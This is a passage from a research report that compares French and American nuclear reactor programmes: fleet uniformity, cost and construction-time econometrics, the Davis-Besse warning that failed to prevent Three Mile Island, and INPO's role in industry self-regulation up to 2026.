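| Reactor vendors | 1.00 (1) | 0.29 (3.4) |
| Architect-engineers | 1.00 (1) | 0.15 (6.5) |
| Pairings of vendor and architect-engineer | 1.00 (1) | about 0.05 (20) |
| Series built to one design | 0.20 (4.9) | no equivalent |

The pairings of vendor and architect-engineer cover only the 108 American reactors that were under construction or on order in 1980. A pairing is the nearest American equivalent of a French series, and by that measure the American fleet was about four times as varied as the French. This probably understates the difference, because plants from the same pairing often did not match. Plants by Combustion Engineering and Bechtel, for example, had different feedwater systems.

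A country that builds its designs one after another will look more uniform at any given moment than over its whole history. *Nuclear reactors' construction costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2013) therefore calculates the same index for the reactor models under construction each time work began on a new reactor. The index averaged 0.47 for France and 0.15 for the United States, which is equivalent to roughly two equal-sized models at a time in France and six or seven in the United States. The paper also counts how many reactors of the same model the same architect-engineer had already completed, which averaged about nine for a French reactor and two for an American one. That count is perhaps the most useful figure, since it measures how much directly relevant experience the builders had.

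The index is an imperfect measure of industrial strategy because a country building only one reactor automatically scores 1. Britain scored 0.86, far above France. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel therefore also considered the number of reactors under construction.

### Attempts to standardize

American regulators were slow to promote standard plants, partly because they thought it was too early to choose a design. Jasper writes that companies in the late 1960s and early 1970s were building plants several times larger than any in operation, and that trying various designs seemed the soundest policy. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, did not set up a licensing programme for standard plants until 1973, a year before orders began to fall.

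The programme offered four routes:

- **Reference plant:** a vendor or architect-engineer got a design approved in advance, and utilities could then cite it in their applications.
- **Duplicate plant:** one or more utilities applied together for several plants of the same design.
- **Replicate plant:** a utility copied a plant that the regulator had already reviewed.
- **Manufacturing licence:** a factory built identical plants and moved them to their sites.

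The first route did little to standardize the parts of the plant that varied most. The vendors' designs were already fixed. Although five architect-engineers submitted designs for the rest of the plant, no utility had used any of them by 1981. Five utilities applied to copy an existing plant, but only one application was still active. Offshore Power Systems, a Westinghouse subsidiary, planned to build eight identical plants on barges in Florida and tow them to their moorings, but it had no orders.

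The regulator had hoped standard designs would save staff time, but at first they took more. Reviewing a standard design took up to 12.6 person-years and 1,060 questions, compared with 6.3 person-years and 700 questions for a custom plant. The extra work would have been reasonable if many utilities had then used the approved design, but few did. The route for duplicate plants worked better. It reduced the review effort substantially, and it was the only route builders used for the parts of the plant outside the reactor system.

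SNUPPS, the group of utilities that bought a common plant from Westinghouse and Bechtel, took the duplicate route. Its members originally applied for six reactors at four sites. They signed separate but nearly identical contracts, and bought almost every item for the common part of the plant from a single supplier so that parts were interchangeable. Each reactor had its own equipment, even at the same site, so the design did not depend on how many reactors a utility bought. The NRC gave the project one manager and one review team. When two of the reactors came up for public hearings, the licensing board did not reopen questions it had already settled. Construction crews worked from detailed models of the plant and shared equipment between sites.

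This was about as close as separate American owners came to a French series, but even with a common design, each owner could still drop out when its circumstances changed. One reactor was dropped soon after the application. The owners of another, Sterling, cancelled it because demand had weakened, local governments had imposed restrictions, and it was unclear what federal regulators would require next. By 1981 the group was down to three, and in the end only Callaway and Wolf Creek were left.

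The idea has since returned with federal support. In July 2026, the Department of Energy announced a conditional commitment to lend $17.5 billion for parts with long delivery times, according to Clean Air Task Force's *The missing link in America's nuclear energy future* (2026). The parts are for up to ten Westinghouse AP1000 reactors.

### The advice to Congress in 1981

*Nuclear Powerplant Standardization* compared four approaches. The mildest was to speed up what the industry was already doing by offering a single licensing step for approved designs. The agency expected this to leave 5 to 13 designs on the market. Another was to standardize training, procedures and terminology but not hardware. A more ambitious plan, the "safety block", would have made one design team responsible for the reactor and everything needed to shut it down safely, with one version for each vendor. The most extreme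 was a single national design, which would take six to ten years to develop and about as long to build.

The Office of Technology Assessment judged the first two the most feasible. It thought common procedures would substantially improve training with little disruption. The safety block would have moved work from architect-engineers to vendors, and critics doubted that all the vendors were qualified to do it. A single design would have carried shared risks, required new legislation, and reduced the vendors to suppliers of parts.

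The agency thought the industry could use the lull in new orders to prepare for standard plants, but it did not expect such plants to simplify training for most utilities. A standard plant would differ from everything a utility already ran, so the utility's staff would have one more type to learn. Training would become easier only for a utility that built several of the same kind. The agency also did not think design mattered more than management, because a well-run custom plant could be safer than a badly run standard one.

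### The case for variety

Some arguments for a varied fleet concern the early years of a technology, when nobody knows which design is best. deLeon (1979), in *Advanced Technology and Public Policy*, drew on weapons research which argued that projects needing major technical advances succeed when they keep competing options open until late in development. Rothwell (2001), in *Standardization, Diversity, and Learning in China's Nuclear Power Program*, applied similar reasoning to China, which was then buying reactors from four vendors in four countries. He argued that buying varied reactors could be a sensible experiment if China later settled on one design, provided it had a programme for learning from the differences. China might also need to run the plants for a while before choosing.

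The American fleet fits this argument poorly. Much of its variety was in pipes, pumps and control rooms, and came from habit and local conditions rather than from tests of one arrangement against another. Utilities also stopped ordering plants before most of the fleet had run, which left no later stage in which to use any results.

A stronger argument for variety is that it limits the damage from a shared fault. Utilities deliberately bought different kinds of power plant, including different reactors, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought events had proved them right. Generic defects had shut down many reactors, but never a major part of the country's nuclear capacity. The agency compared relying on a single reactor design nationwide to having an airline industry whose only jumbo jet was the DC-10 when a defect in its engine mountings grounded it.

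Variety may also make it easier to admit a fault. When inspectors found cracks in steel tubes at French plants in 1979, EDF's unions and a government committee attacked the company for secrecy. French critics told Jasper that EDF was reluctant to acknowledge flaws because shutting down one plant would imply shutting them all down.

But the American fleet was less protected from shared faults than its variety suggests. Designers of two types of General Electric containment had overlooked the forces that arise when steam rushes into the pool of water meant to condense it. The mistake affected 35 plants. Inspectors also found cracks in 18 of the 21 boiling water reactors they examined, at the points where feedwater pipes enter the vessel. Having dozens of owners and a dozen architect-engineers did not prevent these faults from recurring, because they came from designs that the plants had in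 common. The faults were limited to part of the fleet because other vendors had sold different reactors.

Having many owners made the American fleet more flexible when electricity use grew more slowly than expected. Each utility had its own forecast and budget, and utilities delayed or cancelled reactors while France completed more than it needed. This flexibility did not depend on varied designs, since Sterling's owners cancelled a standard reactor as readily as others cancelled custom ones. Jasper argues that the delays were often cheaper than finishing unnecessary plants, and that they gave utilities time to discover that saving energy could cost less than generating it. Many utilities publicly blamed regulators for delays they had chosen themselves. The reactor vendors lost business as a result. Babcock & Wilcox stopped selling large reactors, and Combustion Engineering's nuclear business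 eventually passed to Westinghouse.

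## What the construction records show about cost and speed

France clearly built its reactors faster than the United States did. It is harder to say how much French costs rose and how much of the speed came from having one operator and a few designs.

### Construction times in six countries

Grubler compared the 58 French reactors with an American sample compiled by the energy researchers Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman. The French reactors took an average of 76 months to build, and the American ones took 108. In France, 76 per cent of reactors took less than seven years, compared with fewer than 35 per cent in the American sample. Of the French reactors, 55 per cent took less than six years.

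Pielke (2026) points out in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that American builders needed only 40 to 60 months for each plant they completed in the 1960s. Similar reactors were routinely taking 150 to 200 months by the late 1970s. Even then, construction times varied widely. St. Lucie 2 in Florida took about six years, while Watts Bar 1 in Tennessee took more than 23.

Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel collected construction times for six countries. The table's last column is their index of uniformity, which is 1 when a country is building only one reactor model.

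| Country | Reactors | Average construction time (years) | Uniformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 50 | 4.1 | 0.34 |
| South Korea | 23 | 4.9 | 0.67 |
| France | 58 | 6.5 | 0.47 |
| Canada | 22 | 7.1 | 0.36 |
| United Kingdom | 17 | 8.6 | 0.86 |
| United States | 98 | 9.3 | 0.15 |

Japan built fastest, although its reactors belonged to several regional utilities and it was building a wider range of models than France. Britain had the most uniform programme but built nearly as slowly as the United States. So a country could build quickly without a single operator, and building few models at a time did not guarantee speed.

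### How much French costs rose

Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, concluded that even the French programme was a case of negative learning. Because he had no costs for individual reactors, he used EDF's total construction spending for each year, which the government published in 2000, and the dates when work on each reactor began and ended. He assumed that spending on a reactor climbs to a peak and then falls, as records from plants such as Tricastin suggested. He then estimated how much capacity each year's spending had paid for.

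By this method, the cost per kilowatt in 1998 francs rose from about 4,200 in 1974 to 7,000 in 1984 and 10,000 in 1990. It was about 14,500 for the four N4 reactors at the end of the programme, roughly 3.5 times the cost of the first 900-megawatt units. Grubler tried 24 combinations of data and assumptions, and the cost rose by a factor of 3 to 4.2.

The N4 figure is the least certain. The method works best when many reactors are under construction, because errors in assigning spending to individual reactors tend to cancel out. After 1990, too few were being built for yearly estimates, so Grubler used one average for the rest of the decade. His figures show costs rising by a factor of about 2.4 up to 1990.

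In 2012 France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes, published construction costs for each pair of reactors. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012) used these costs to re-examine the programme in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*. The table gives the averages and ranges from their list of 29 pairs, in 2010 euros per kilowatt.

| Series | Pairs | Average cost | Cheapest and dearest pair |
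|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 3 | 874 | 836–899 |
| CP1 | 9 | 1,066 | 822–1,247 |
| CP2 | 5 | 1,124 | 978–1,253 |
| P4 | 4 | 1,276 | 1,129–1,531 |
| P'4 | 6 | 1,219 | 1,083–1,358 |
| N4 | 2 | 1,443 | 1,251–1,635 |

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque estimate that construction costs rose by about 50%, from €836 per kilowatt at Fessenheim, the first pair of reactors, to €1,251 at Civaux, the last. This estimate depends heavily on using Civaux as the endpoint, because Chooz, the other N4 pair, cost almost twice as much as Fessenheim.

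Part of the disagreement with Grubler comes from counting different costs. His total for the programme included interest during construction, while the court's figures for each pair of reactors are overnight costs, which exclude it. The N4 reactors took about twice as long to build as the first series, so interest would have added more to their cost.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) point out in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* that the court's figures also leave out €10 billion of construction costs for engineering, labour and start-up. Adding them raises the total from €73 billion to €83 billion, and the €23 billion of interest that EDF reported brings it to €106 billion. If the missing €10 billion were spread evenly over the fleet, it would raise costs without changing the trend. But a new design needs more engineering than a repeat, so the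 omission probably understates the cost of the later reactors in particular.

Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel later obtained the engineering costs from EDF. With these included, the cost per kilowatt rose from €920 for an early pair of reactors to €2,200 for Chooz, so the best estimate is that French overnight costs somewhat more than doubled. American costs rose about fourteenfold on the same measure, from €600 at Turkey Point 3 in 1972 to €8,500 at Shoreham in 1989. France started from a higher cost than the United States but limited the increase.

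### Did French builders learn within a series?

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also looked for learning, which is hard to find in the French record because reactors got bigger, took longer to build and came from more experienced builders at the same time. An ordinary regression could not separate these effects, and none of its estimates was statistically significant. They then used principal component regression, which combines factors that move together into a few composite ones before estimating their effects.

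In this second analysis, each reactor that EDF had already completed raised the cost of the next by about 1.2 per cent. If the completed reactor was in the same size class as the next, it also lowered that cost by 0.5 per cent, and if it was in the same series, by another 0.6 per cent. On these estimates, repetition roughly offset whatever was pushing costs up, so costs within a series stayed almost flat.

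The costs of individual plants fit this reading. EDF built at least two pairs of reactors of the same series at nine sites, where the second pair should have benefited most from the first. The second pair was cheaper at five sites, including Paluel, where the cost fell from €1,531 to €1,157, and more expensive at the other four.

Some of the increase may have paid for better reactors. In the analysis, reactors that cost more later had fewer automatic shutdowns and lost less output to unplanned problems. This is compatible with Grubler's view that safety was not the main motive for the new designs, since a change made for other reasons can still improve reliability.

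### The value of one more identical reactor

Comparing France with the United States gives more variation to analyze. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel combined 128 observations from the two countries, counting each pair of French reactors as one. The figures used here come from the 2013 version of their study, and the abstract of the 2015 journal article reports the same main findings.

Cost and construction time affect each other, which complicates any estimate. A delay raises costs because workers and equipment stand idle, but a utility can also spend more in order to finish sooner. The study therefore has one equation for each. In simplified form they are:

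ln(cost) = a × ln(time) + b × ln(size) + c × ln(experience) + other factors

ln(time) = d × ln(expected demand) + e × ln(size) + f × ln(experience) + g × H + other factors

Cost is the overnight cost per kilowatt, and H is the index of uniformity. Both sides of each equation are in logarithms, so a coefficient gives the percentage change in cost or time for a 1 per cent change in the factor. Both equations control for lasting differences between the countries, trends over time and major accidents.

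The researchers use expected growth in electricity demand as an instrument, meaning a factor that affects construction time but should not affect cost in any other way. A utility that expects demand to grow quickly has a reason to finish sooner. The researchers estimate how a delay affects cost by using only the changes in construction time that follow from expected demand. This estimate could be biased if a boom in demand also leads many utilities to build at once and bid up wages. The researchers tried to account for this by controlling for labour and cement prices and the number of reactors under construction.

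The table lists the main results of their basic model. "Unclear" means the estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5 per cent level.

| Factor | Coefficient for cost | Coefficient for time |
|---|---|---|
| Construction time | 1.933 | not applicable |
| Expected demand growth | not applicable | −1.235 |
| Size of reactor | −0.769 | 0.125 |
| Experience: same model, same architect-engineer | −0.142 | unclear |
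| Experience: same model, other architect-engineers | unclear | unclear |
| Experience: other models, same architect-engineer | unclear | 0.026 |
| Experience: other models, other architect-engineers | unclear | 0.141 |
| Uniformity of models under construction | unclear | −0.566 |
| Number of reactors under construction | 0.313 | −0.071 |
| Utility is its own architect-engineer | −0.256 | unclear |

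Only one kind of experience lowered costs: earlier reactors of the same model by the same architect-engineer. Experience with a different model did not help, and neither did another firm's experience with the same model. After allowing for a tiny effect through construction time, the coefficient for this experience is −0.124. The researchers take this to mean that a second identical unit costs 12.4 per cent less than the first. But that treats a doubling of experience as if it were a small percentage change. The correct calculation is:

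2^(−0.124) ≈ 0.92

The second unit therefore costs about 8 per cent less than the first, whereas Wright found that labour per airframe fell by about a fifth with each doubling of cumulative output. The saving from each further unit shrinks quickly. The tenth costs only about 1.3 per cent less than the ninth, though 25 per cent less than the first.

By these estimates, a reactor with about nine such predecessors, the French average, would cost about 14 per cent less than one with about two, the American average. That saving is useful but far too small to explain why American costs rose so much more.

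Delay had a much larger effect. If construction takes 10 per cent longer, the overnight cost, which excludes interest, rises by about 20 per cent. This estimate is less stable than the one for experience. When the researchers added a measure of nuclear patents to the model, the coefficient fell from 1.933 to 1.064 and became much less certain, though it still linked longer construction to higher costs.

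Building fewer reactor models at once shortened construction. Raising the index from the American average of 0.15 to the French average of 0.47 would cut construction time by about 17 per cent. In a separate analysis of all six countries, the reduction is 9 to 14 per cent. France's average construction time was 30 per cent shorter than the American average, so uniformity might account for a quarter to a half of the difference. The researchers suggest that uniformity saves time because regulators have fewer designs to assess and suppliers have fewer kinds of parts to make.

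The coefficients for other models associate more industry experience with slower construction. They are harder to interpret because the experience count grows over time, so it probably also reflects tougher rules and more complicated plants that the regression's time trend does not fully capture.

### The wider record and its critics

The French and American results might not apply elsewhere. In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all those ever built. Lovering and Nordhaus worked at the Breakthrough Institute, an American research group that supports nuclear power. The institute's summary, *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, presents the United States as an outlier. Costs rose much less in most other countries, and in South Korea they fell. The three researchers concluded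 that nuclear technology does not inherently become more expensive. In *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, Nordhaus attributes the trends to each country's policies and institutions.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler replied that South Korea was the only country in the data where costs fell in the modern era. They also argued that one could learn little about large reactors from the falling costs of small American demonstration plants in the 1950s and 1960s. They objected most to leaving interest out of the costs, because no utility can build a reactor overnight and slow construction is one of the technology's main risks.

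Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues made the same objection in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*. They noted that, by the original study's figures, interest averaged 46 per cent of the upfront cost of an American reactor. They also questioned the South Korean figures, which came privately from the country's nuclear utility. The study gave the number of South Korean reactors as 24, 25, 26 and 28 in different places, and some of those reactors were unfinished.

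In *Apples and oranges*, Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) answered that financing conditions differ so much between countries and periods that including interest would hide any trend in construction costs. They also accused their critics of confusing whether later reactors cost more than earlier ones with whether a reactor costs more than its builders expected.

Each side uses a reasonable measure, but for a different purpose. Overnight cost, which excludes interest, is better for judging whether builders became more efficient. The total including interest is what the owner pays, and by that measure France's shorter construction times saved more money than the overnight figures show.

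South Korea is a useful comparison because one company owns and runs all its reactors and, according to the Breakthrough Institute, also designs and builds them. The institute describes a continuous fall in costs, but Pielke's account of the same data shows a fall followed by a rise. The cost per kilowatt fell from about $3,500 for the first reactor, begun in 1972, to $1,690 for a pair begun in 1997. It then rose to between $1,762 and $2,061 for a larger design, which also took longer to build. As in France, a change of design interrupted the gains. If the utility's figures are right, costs can fall under a single operator that repeats its designs, but we can't tell from one country whether the single operator was the cause.

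### Other explanations for French speed

France also had steady orders, state backing, an established American design and little outside interference. Any of these might have made construction fast even if France had had more than one operator.

There is good evidence that steady orders speed up construction. In Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's model, construction takes about 14 per cent longer when expected demand growth is 10 per cent lower. American utilities delayed plants when demand weakened, whereas EDF kept building at full pace until the early 1980s, so some of the French speed came from building too many reactors. In the same model, doubling the number of reactors under construction shortens each project by about 5 per cent but raises its cost, perhaps because it strains suppliers.

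State backing is harder to test. EDF could borrow on a scale that few American utilities could match, so it was less likely to stop work for lack of money. But the model does not include borrowing costs. EDF also had this advantage throughout the programme, so the analysis cannot separate its effect from the effects of anything else that stayed constant in France.

The licensed design alone cannot explain much of France's faster construction, because American utilities bought similar reactors from Westinghouse and took longer to build them. France's later start may have mattered more. South Korea also began with large imported reactors and skipped the demonstration stage. Within France, the licensed series took less time to build than the N4, but design explains only part of the difference, because the N4 was also larger and EDF deliberately prolonged its last projects.

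Jack Devanney, who writes about nuclear costs, argues that commentators give standardization too much credit. He thinks France succeeded because it had no independent regulator and EDF in effect regulated itself until the 1990s. He sees no learning curve in the French data and points out that even the cheapest French plants cost twice as much as the cheapest American ones.

American experience supports part of this argument. The number of official guides on acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to a 1981 study that Pielke cites. Some changes applied to plants already under construction, so builders had to tear out finished work. Reactors under construction at the time of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident and completed afterwards had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. Berthélemy and Escobar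 Rangel estimate that the accident lengthened American construction times by about 31 per cent, but they found no clear effect in France.

However, the timing of the French slowdown does not fit Devanney's account. EDF began the slower-to-build P'4 series in 1979 and the N4 in 1984, long before France had an independent regulator, and the pressure for new designs came mainly from the industry itself. This also counts against Devanney's claim that voluntary improvements reduce costs and construction times. Regulation was not the only problem in the United States either. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler note that 40 per cent of American cancellations came before the accident.

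Local opposition could also slow construction where regional governments have more power. Benson (2022) tested this in *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* with data on reactors worldwide. Countries one standard deviation more decentralized took about 9.5 per cent longer to build a reactor, or eight months longer for a typical large one. But the link was no longer statistically significant when Benson compared only reactors of the same model. Many models were built in only one country or a few similar ones, so there may have been too little variation in decentralization to detect an effect.

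### Differences inside the United States

Costs varied widely among American plants, even though they had the same federal regulator and many had the same vendor. Among reactors completed in 1986, Catawba 2 in South Carolina cost about €2,000 per kilowatt and Hope Creek in New Jersey about €6,250. Differences in wages and sites may account for some of this threefold gap, but federal rules alone cannot explain it.

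Duke Power was its own architect-engineer at Catawba, and utilities that took on this role seem to have built more cheaply in general. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel estimate a coefficient of −0.256, which means that their plants cost about 23 per cent less. EDF always filled the role, and the model controls separately for differences between the countries. The estimate therefore comes entirely from comparing American plants with one another, so it cannot simply reflect French state finance or regulation.

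Earlier American research reached a similar conclusion. According to Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, economists found clear learning only where utilities managed construction themselves. Robin Cantor and James Hewlett suggested in 1988 that experienced outside builders did learn, but had enough market power to keep the savings. McCabe instead blamed cost-plus-fee contracts, which gave builders little reason to cut costs. Both explanations concern who benefits from greater efficiency, and a utility that does its own engineering keeps the savings whether it is the country's only operator or one of fifty.

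Selection may partly explain the advantage, since a utility that manages its own construction is likely to have stronger engineers and managers already. Forcing a weak utility to do the same would probably not have made its plants 23 per cent cheaper.

Repetition, unlike good management, depends on how many reactors each builder gets to build. Few American utilities built enough to repeat a design, and although the architect-engineers built many more, they often built different models. According to the learning estimates, a builder's sixth identical reactor would cost about 20 per cent less than its first, and its twelfth about 27 per cent less. Several large operators that each repeated one design could therefore have had much of the benefit, so the estimates do not imply that a country needs a single operator.

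## Three Mile Island: a warning that did not reach the next owner

Reactor builders can learn by repeating a design, but operators also have to learn from faults at other plants. The American nuclear industry did this badly in the 1970s, which contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Eighteen months earlier, staff at a similar plant in Ohio had made the same mistake as the Three Mile Island operators, without serious harm. Several engineers who studied that kind of event saw the danger, but their warnings never reached the company that ran Three Mile Island.

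### Davis-Besse, September 1977

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio has a pressurized water reactor from Babcock & Wilcox (B&W), the smallest of the four American vendors. On 24 September 1977, its steam generators lost their supply of feedwater. Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty, describes the event in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. With no water to boil, the steam generators stopped removing heat. The primary water heated up and expanded, raising the pressure until the relief valve on the pressurizer opened. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open and the primary circuit kept losing water.

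The instruments then misled the control-room crew, who judged the amount of water in the primary circuit by the level in the pressurizer. That level is usually a good guide, but this leak was at the top of the pressurizer. As the pressure fell, hot water elsewhere in the circuit turned to steam and pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level rose while the circuit was emptying.

President Jimmy Carter later appointed a commission under John Kemeny to investigate the 1979 accident, and the *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* also covers Davis-Besse. The commission found that the Davis-Besse crew had wrongly interfered with the emergency injection pumps, apparently because the level was rising. After about 20 minutes the crew stopped the leak by closing the block valve, a second valve on the same pipe. The event had no serious consequences because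 the reactor had been running at only 9 per cent of full power, which left little decay heat to remove.

### Where the warning stopped

B&W and the NRC both investigated. In November 1977 Joseph Kelly, an engineer at B&W, proposed telling customers when it was safe to stop the injection pumps. Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, pursued the issue in a memo to the licensing manager on 9 February 1978, *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection* (Dunn, 1978). He insisted that crews keep the pumps at full flow until injection could fully make up for the heat the reactor was producing. An internal B&W memo warned that if the reactor had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered.

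The proposal then stalled between departments. The staff who dealt with customers worried that leaving the pumps on would fill the pressurizer completely, which engineers call "going solid". A full pressurizer has no cushion of steam, so the pressure can rise sharply and damage the circuit. In August 1978 the staff asked another department to settle the question, and B&W had still not sent new instructions when the accident happened.

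A second warning came from an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a large federal utility. He had worked out independently that the pressurizer level could rise while the pressure fell, and that this could confuse a crew. B&W received his report in April 1978, took nine months to reply and never told its other customers about it. The NRC and its advisory committee on reactor safety also received the analysis, but neither told the utilities.

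In January 1978 an NRC official also pointed out that crews were likely to make this kind of mistake, but the agency did not pass the warning on either. Davis-Besse was not an isolated case. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at B&W plants before the Three Mile Island accident, and B&W had not told its customers about the failures.

### Three Mile Island, March 1979

On 28 March 1979, the feedwater stopped at the second reactor at Three Mile Island. The first events were almost the same as at Davis-Besse.

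| | Davis-Besse, 1977 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at the start | 9 per cent | 97 per cent |
| First failure | Loss of feedwater | Loss of feedwater |
| Relief valve | Stuck open | Stuck open |
| Pressurizer | Level rose as pressure fell | Level rose as pressure fell |
| Emergency injection | Crew interfered with it | Crew cut it from 1,000 to under 100 gallons a minute |
| Time until the leak stopped | About 20 minutes | Over 2 hours |
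| Result | No serious consequences | Severe damage to the core |

The crew thought the relief valve had closed because a light in the control room had gone out, but the light showed only whether the control system had sent a signal to close the valve. The utility had installed the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. More than a hundred alarms went off in the early stages of the accident, and the crew had no way to silence the unimportant ones. The emergency procedure for a stuck valve did not explain that the plant would keep losing coolant until someone closed the block valve.

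The crew cut back the injection because they were afraid of the reactor's cooling system filling completely with water, known as "going solid". Much of the core was uncovered for long periods, and the metal cladding failed on about 90 per cent of the fuel rods. Hot cladding also reacted with steam to produce hydrogen, which burned inside the containment. The plant kept in almost all of the radioactive iodine that escaped from the fuel, but the Kemeny Commission expected the accident to cost at least $1 billion. The commission concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the crew had left the injection pumps alone, which is what Dunn had wanted B&W to tell its customers to do.

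The regulator had been concentrating on large pipe breaks, but an official study in 1974 had shown that small leaks were much more likely and could do as much damage. The commission concluded from that study that an accident like this one should have been expected within the first 400 reactor-years of American operation, a total the fleet had already passed.

### Was variety to blame?

The two plants had the same vendor and the same kind of relief valve, and their crews made the same error. Dunn's advice would have applied to both with little change, so it is hard to blame the variety of the American fleet for the failure to pass on the warning. If anything, the case shows how a common design can improve safety, because B&W's engineers could see from a harmless event at one plant what might happen at another.

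Differences between American plants made the warning easier to overlook. The reactors at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island came from the same vendor, but the rest of each plant was different, and each utility trained its own staff. Burns and Roe, the architect-engineer for Three Mile Island, had never systematically checked how well the control room would work in a serious accident. The NRC had to follow four vendors' reactors in dozens of different plants, so an event at Davis-Besse could look like a local problem. Engineers in a standardized fleet like EDF's would have had more reason to assume it could happen elsewhere.

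Key people had already seen that what happened at Davis-Besse could happen at other plants, but nobody was responsible for telling the other owners and checking that they had acted. Vendors had to report serious defects to the NRC, but this did not ensure that crews at other plants heard of them. According to Devanney's *TMI Lessons*, Metropolitan Edison, the utility that ran Three Mile Island, sought $4 billion from the NRC for failing to tell it about Davis-Besse. The NRC rejected the claim, and a federal appeals court later ruled that the law protected the agency's discretion over such warnings.

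A duty to send warnings would not have been enough either, because Metropolitan Edison handled incoming news badly. Analysts without a nuclear background screened reports from other plants. A report could take months to reach the training department and then wait months more to be read, so even a prompt letter from B&W might have gone unread. The department held one two-hour class a year on events at other plants.

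A single operator would have removed one obstacle, since the crews in Ohio and Pennsylvania would have worked for the same company and could have shared instructors. The other obstacles would have remained, because Dunn's warning got lost inside a single company, among people who could have walked to each other's offices. Unclear responsibility for acting on experience therefore explains the failure better than variety or the number of owners does, although having many owners meant that more people had to be told.

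The NRC's own inquiry, led by the Washington lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, also blamed management more than equipment. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* groups many of the Kemeny Commission's recommendations under four themes. Two of these, learning from experience and the involvement of senior managers, became central to the industry's response.

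### A club of owners

In December 1979, the American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund and whose inspections they accept voluntarily. Its first task was to collect reports of events at its members' plants, work out which ones mattered to other plants and send out the lessons, which nobody had done in 1978. It still does this, and it also exchanges reports with the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which operators founded in 1989 after the Chernobyl accident.

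INPO also sends teams to inspect each plant. The teams include staff from other utilities, who know from their own work what a well-run plant looks like. They compare the plant with the best practice in the industry, a higher standard than the legal minimum the NRC enforces. INPO then scores the plant from 1 (the best) to 4 (serious problems). It keeps the scores and reports confidential, partly so that staff will speak openly about their mistakes.

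The scores still matter because the chief executives of rival plants see them. Reliabilityweb's *learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power* describes a closed session at INPO's annual conference in which the chief executives see all the plants ranked from best to worst. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, credited INPO's success to the chief executives' involvement. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), he said he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors in Michigan but knew less about two of its coal-fired units in Ohio.

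INPO did not have this authority from the start. Michael Wallace recalls in slides for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, that some members challenged it during its first five years. Senior executives reviewed the organisation and decided to strengthen it. If a plant does not improve, INPO can take the matter as far as the owner's board, and its pressure has led to shutdowns and changes of leadership. A poor rating can also affect a utility's insurance costs, so the owner has a financial reason to respond even though the public never learns the rating.

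### How well it worked

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known study of INPO, the political scientist Joseph Rees argues that the industry transformed its safety standards after 1979 and that INPO was a major force behind the change. The title refers to the fear that another accident at any plant could ruin every nuclear utility, including the well-run ones. Each owner therefore had a stake in how the others behaved. Rees calls the result "communitarian regulation" and considers it evidence that an industry can regulate itself effectively.

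Some statistical evidence supports this. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), an E&E News article, cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects on the fleet and linked its work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. INPO's executives say that even a simple emergency shutdown costs a plant about $10 million, so better safety practice can pay for itself.

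It is harder to show that INPO prevented accidents. The United States has had no accident on the scale of Three Mile Island since INPO's founding, but such accidents were rare before then too. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, and utilities were gaining experience, so not all of the improvement is due to INPO. Much of the praise comes from people who ran it or belonged to it, and confidentiality makes their account difficult to check.

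INPO's record also includes clear failures. It criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years before the NRC ordered the plant to shut down in 1987 because control-room staff were sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board, and the top executives left. Peer pressure seems to have needed the backing of a public regulator. Davis-Besse itself ran until 2002 with deep corrosion in its vessel head, despite two decades of INPO oversight.

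James Ellis, a former president of INPO, has listed conditions that helped it and that other industries may lack. Its members had all been through the same transforming event. They were mostly regional companies that competed little, and they had few trade secrets to protect. He also describes their technology as "essentially identical", which is surprising for a fleet known for its variety, but the reactors were alike in the ways that mattered for many of INPO's lessons, such as how crews should read their instruments and when they should stop the pumps.

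Ellis's list is evidence that safety learning does not require a single operator. Dozens of American companies shared news once they had an organisation to do it and little commercial reason not to. They did so with the same mixed fleet they had in 1979.

### The start-ups of 2026

INPO now faces companies that do not share that history. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, but membership is voluntary, and several start-ups developing new reactors have been reluctant to join. Camacho found in April 2026 that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. The government wanted the pilot programme to produce working reactors by 4 July.

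Oklo hoped to join the supplier programme as early as 2026. Aalo Atomics thought it was too early to commit because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee very small reactors, but said it was using INPO's best practices in the meantime. Last Energy and Deep Fission did not rule out joining, and four other companies did not say whether they would.

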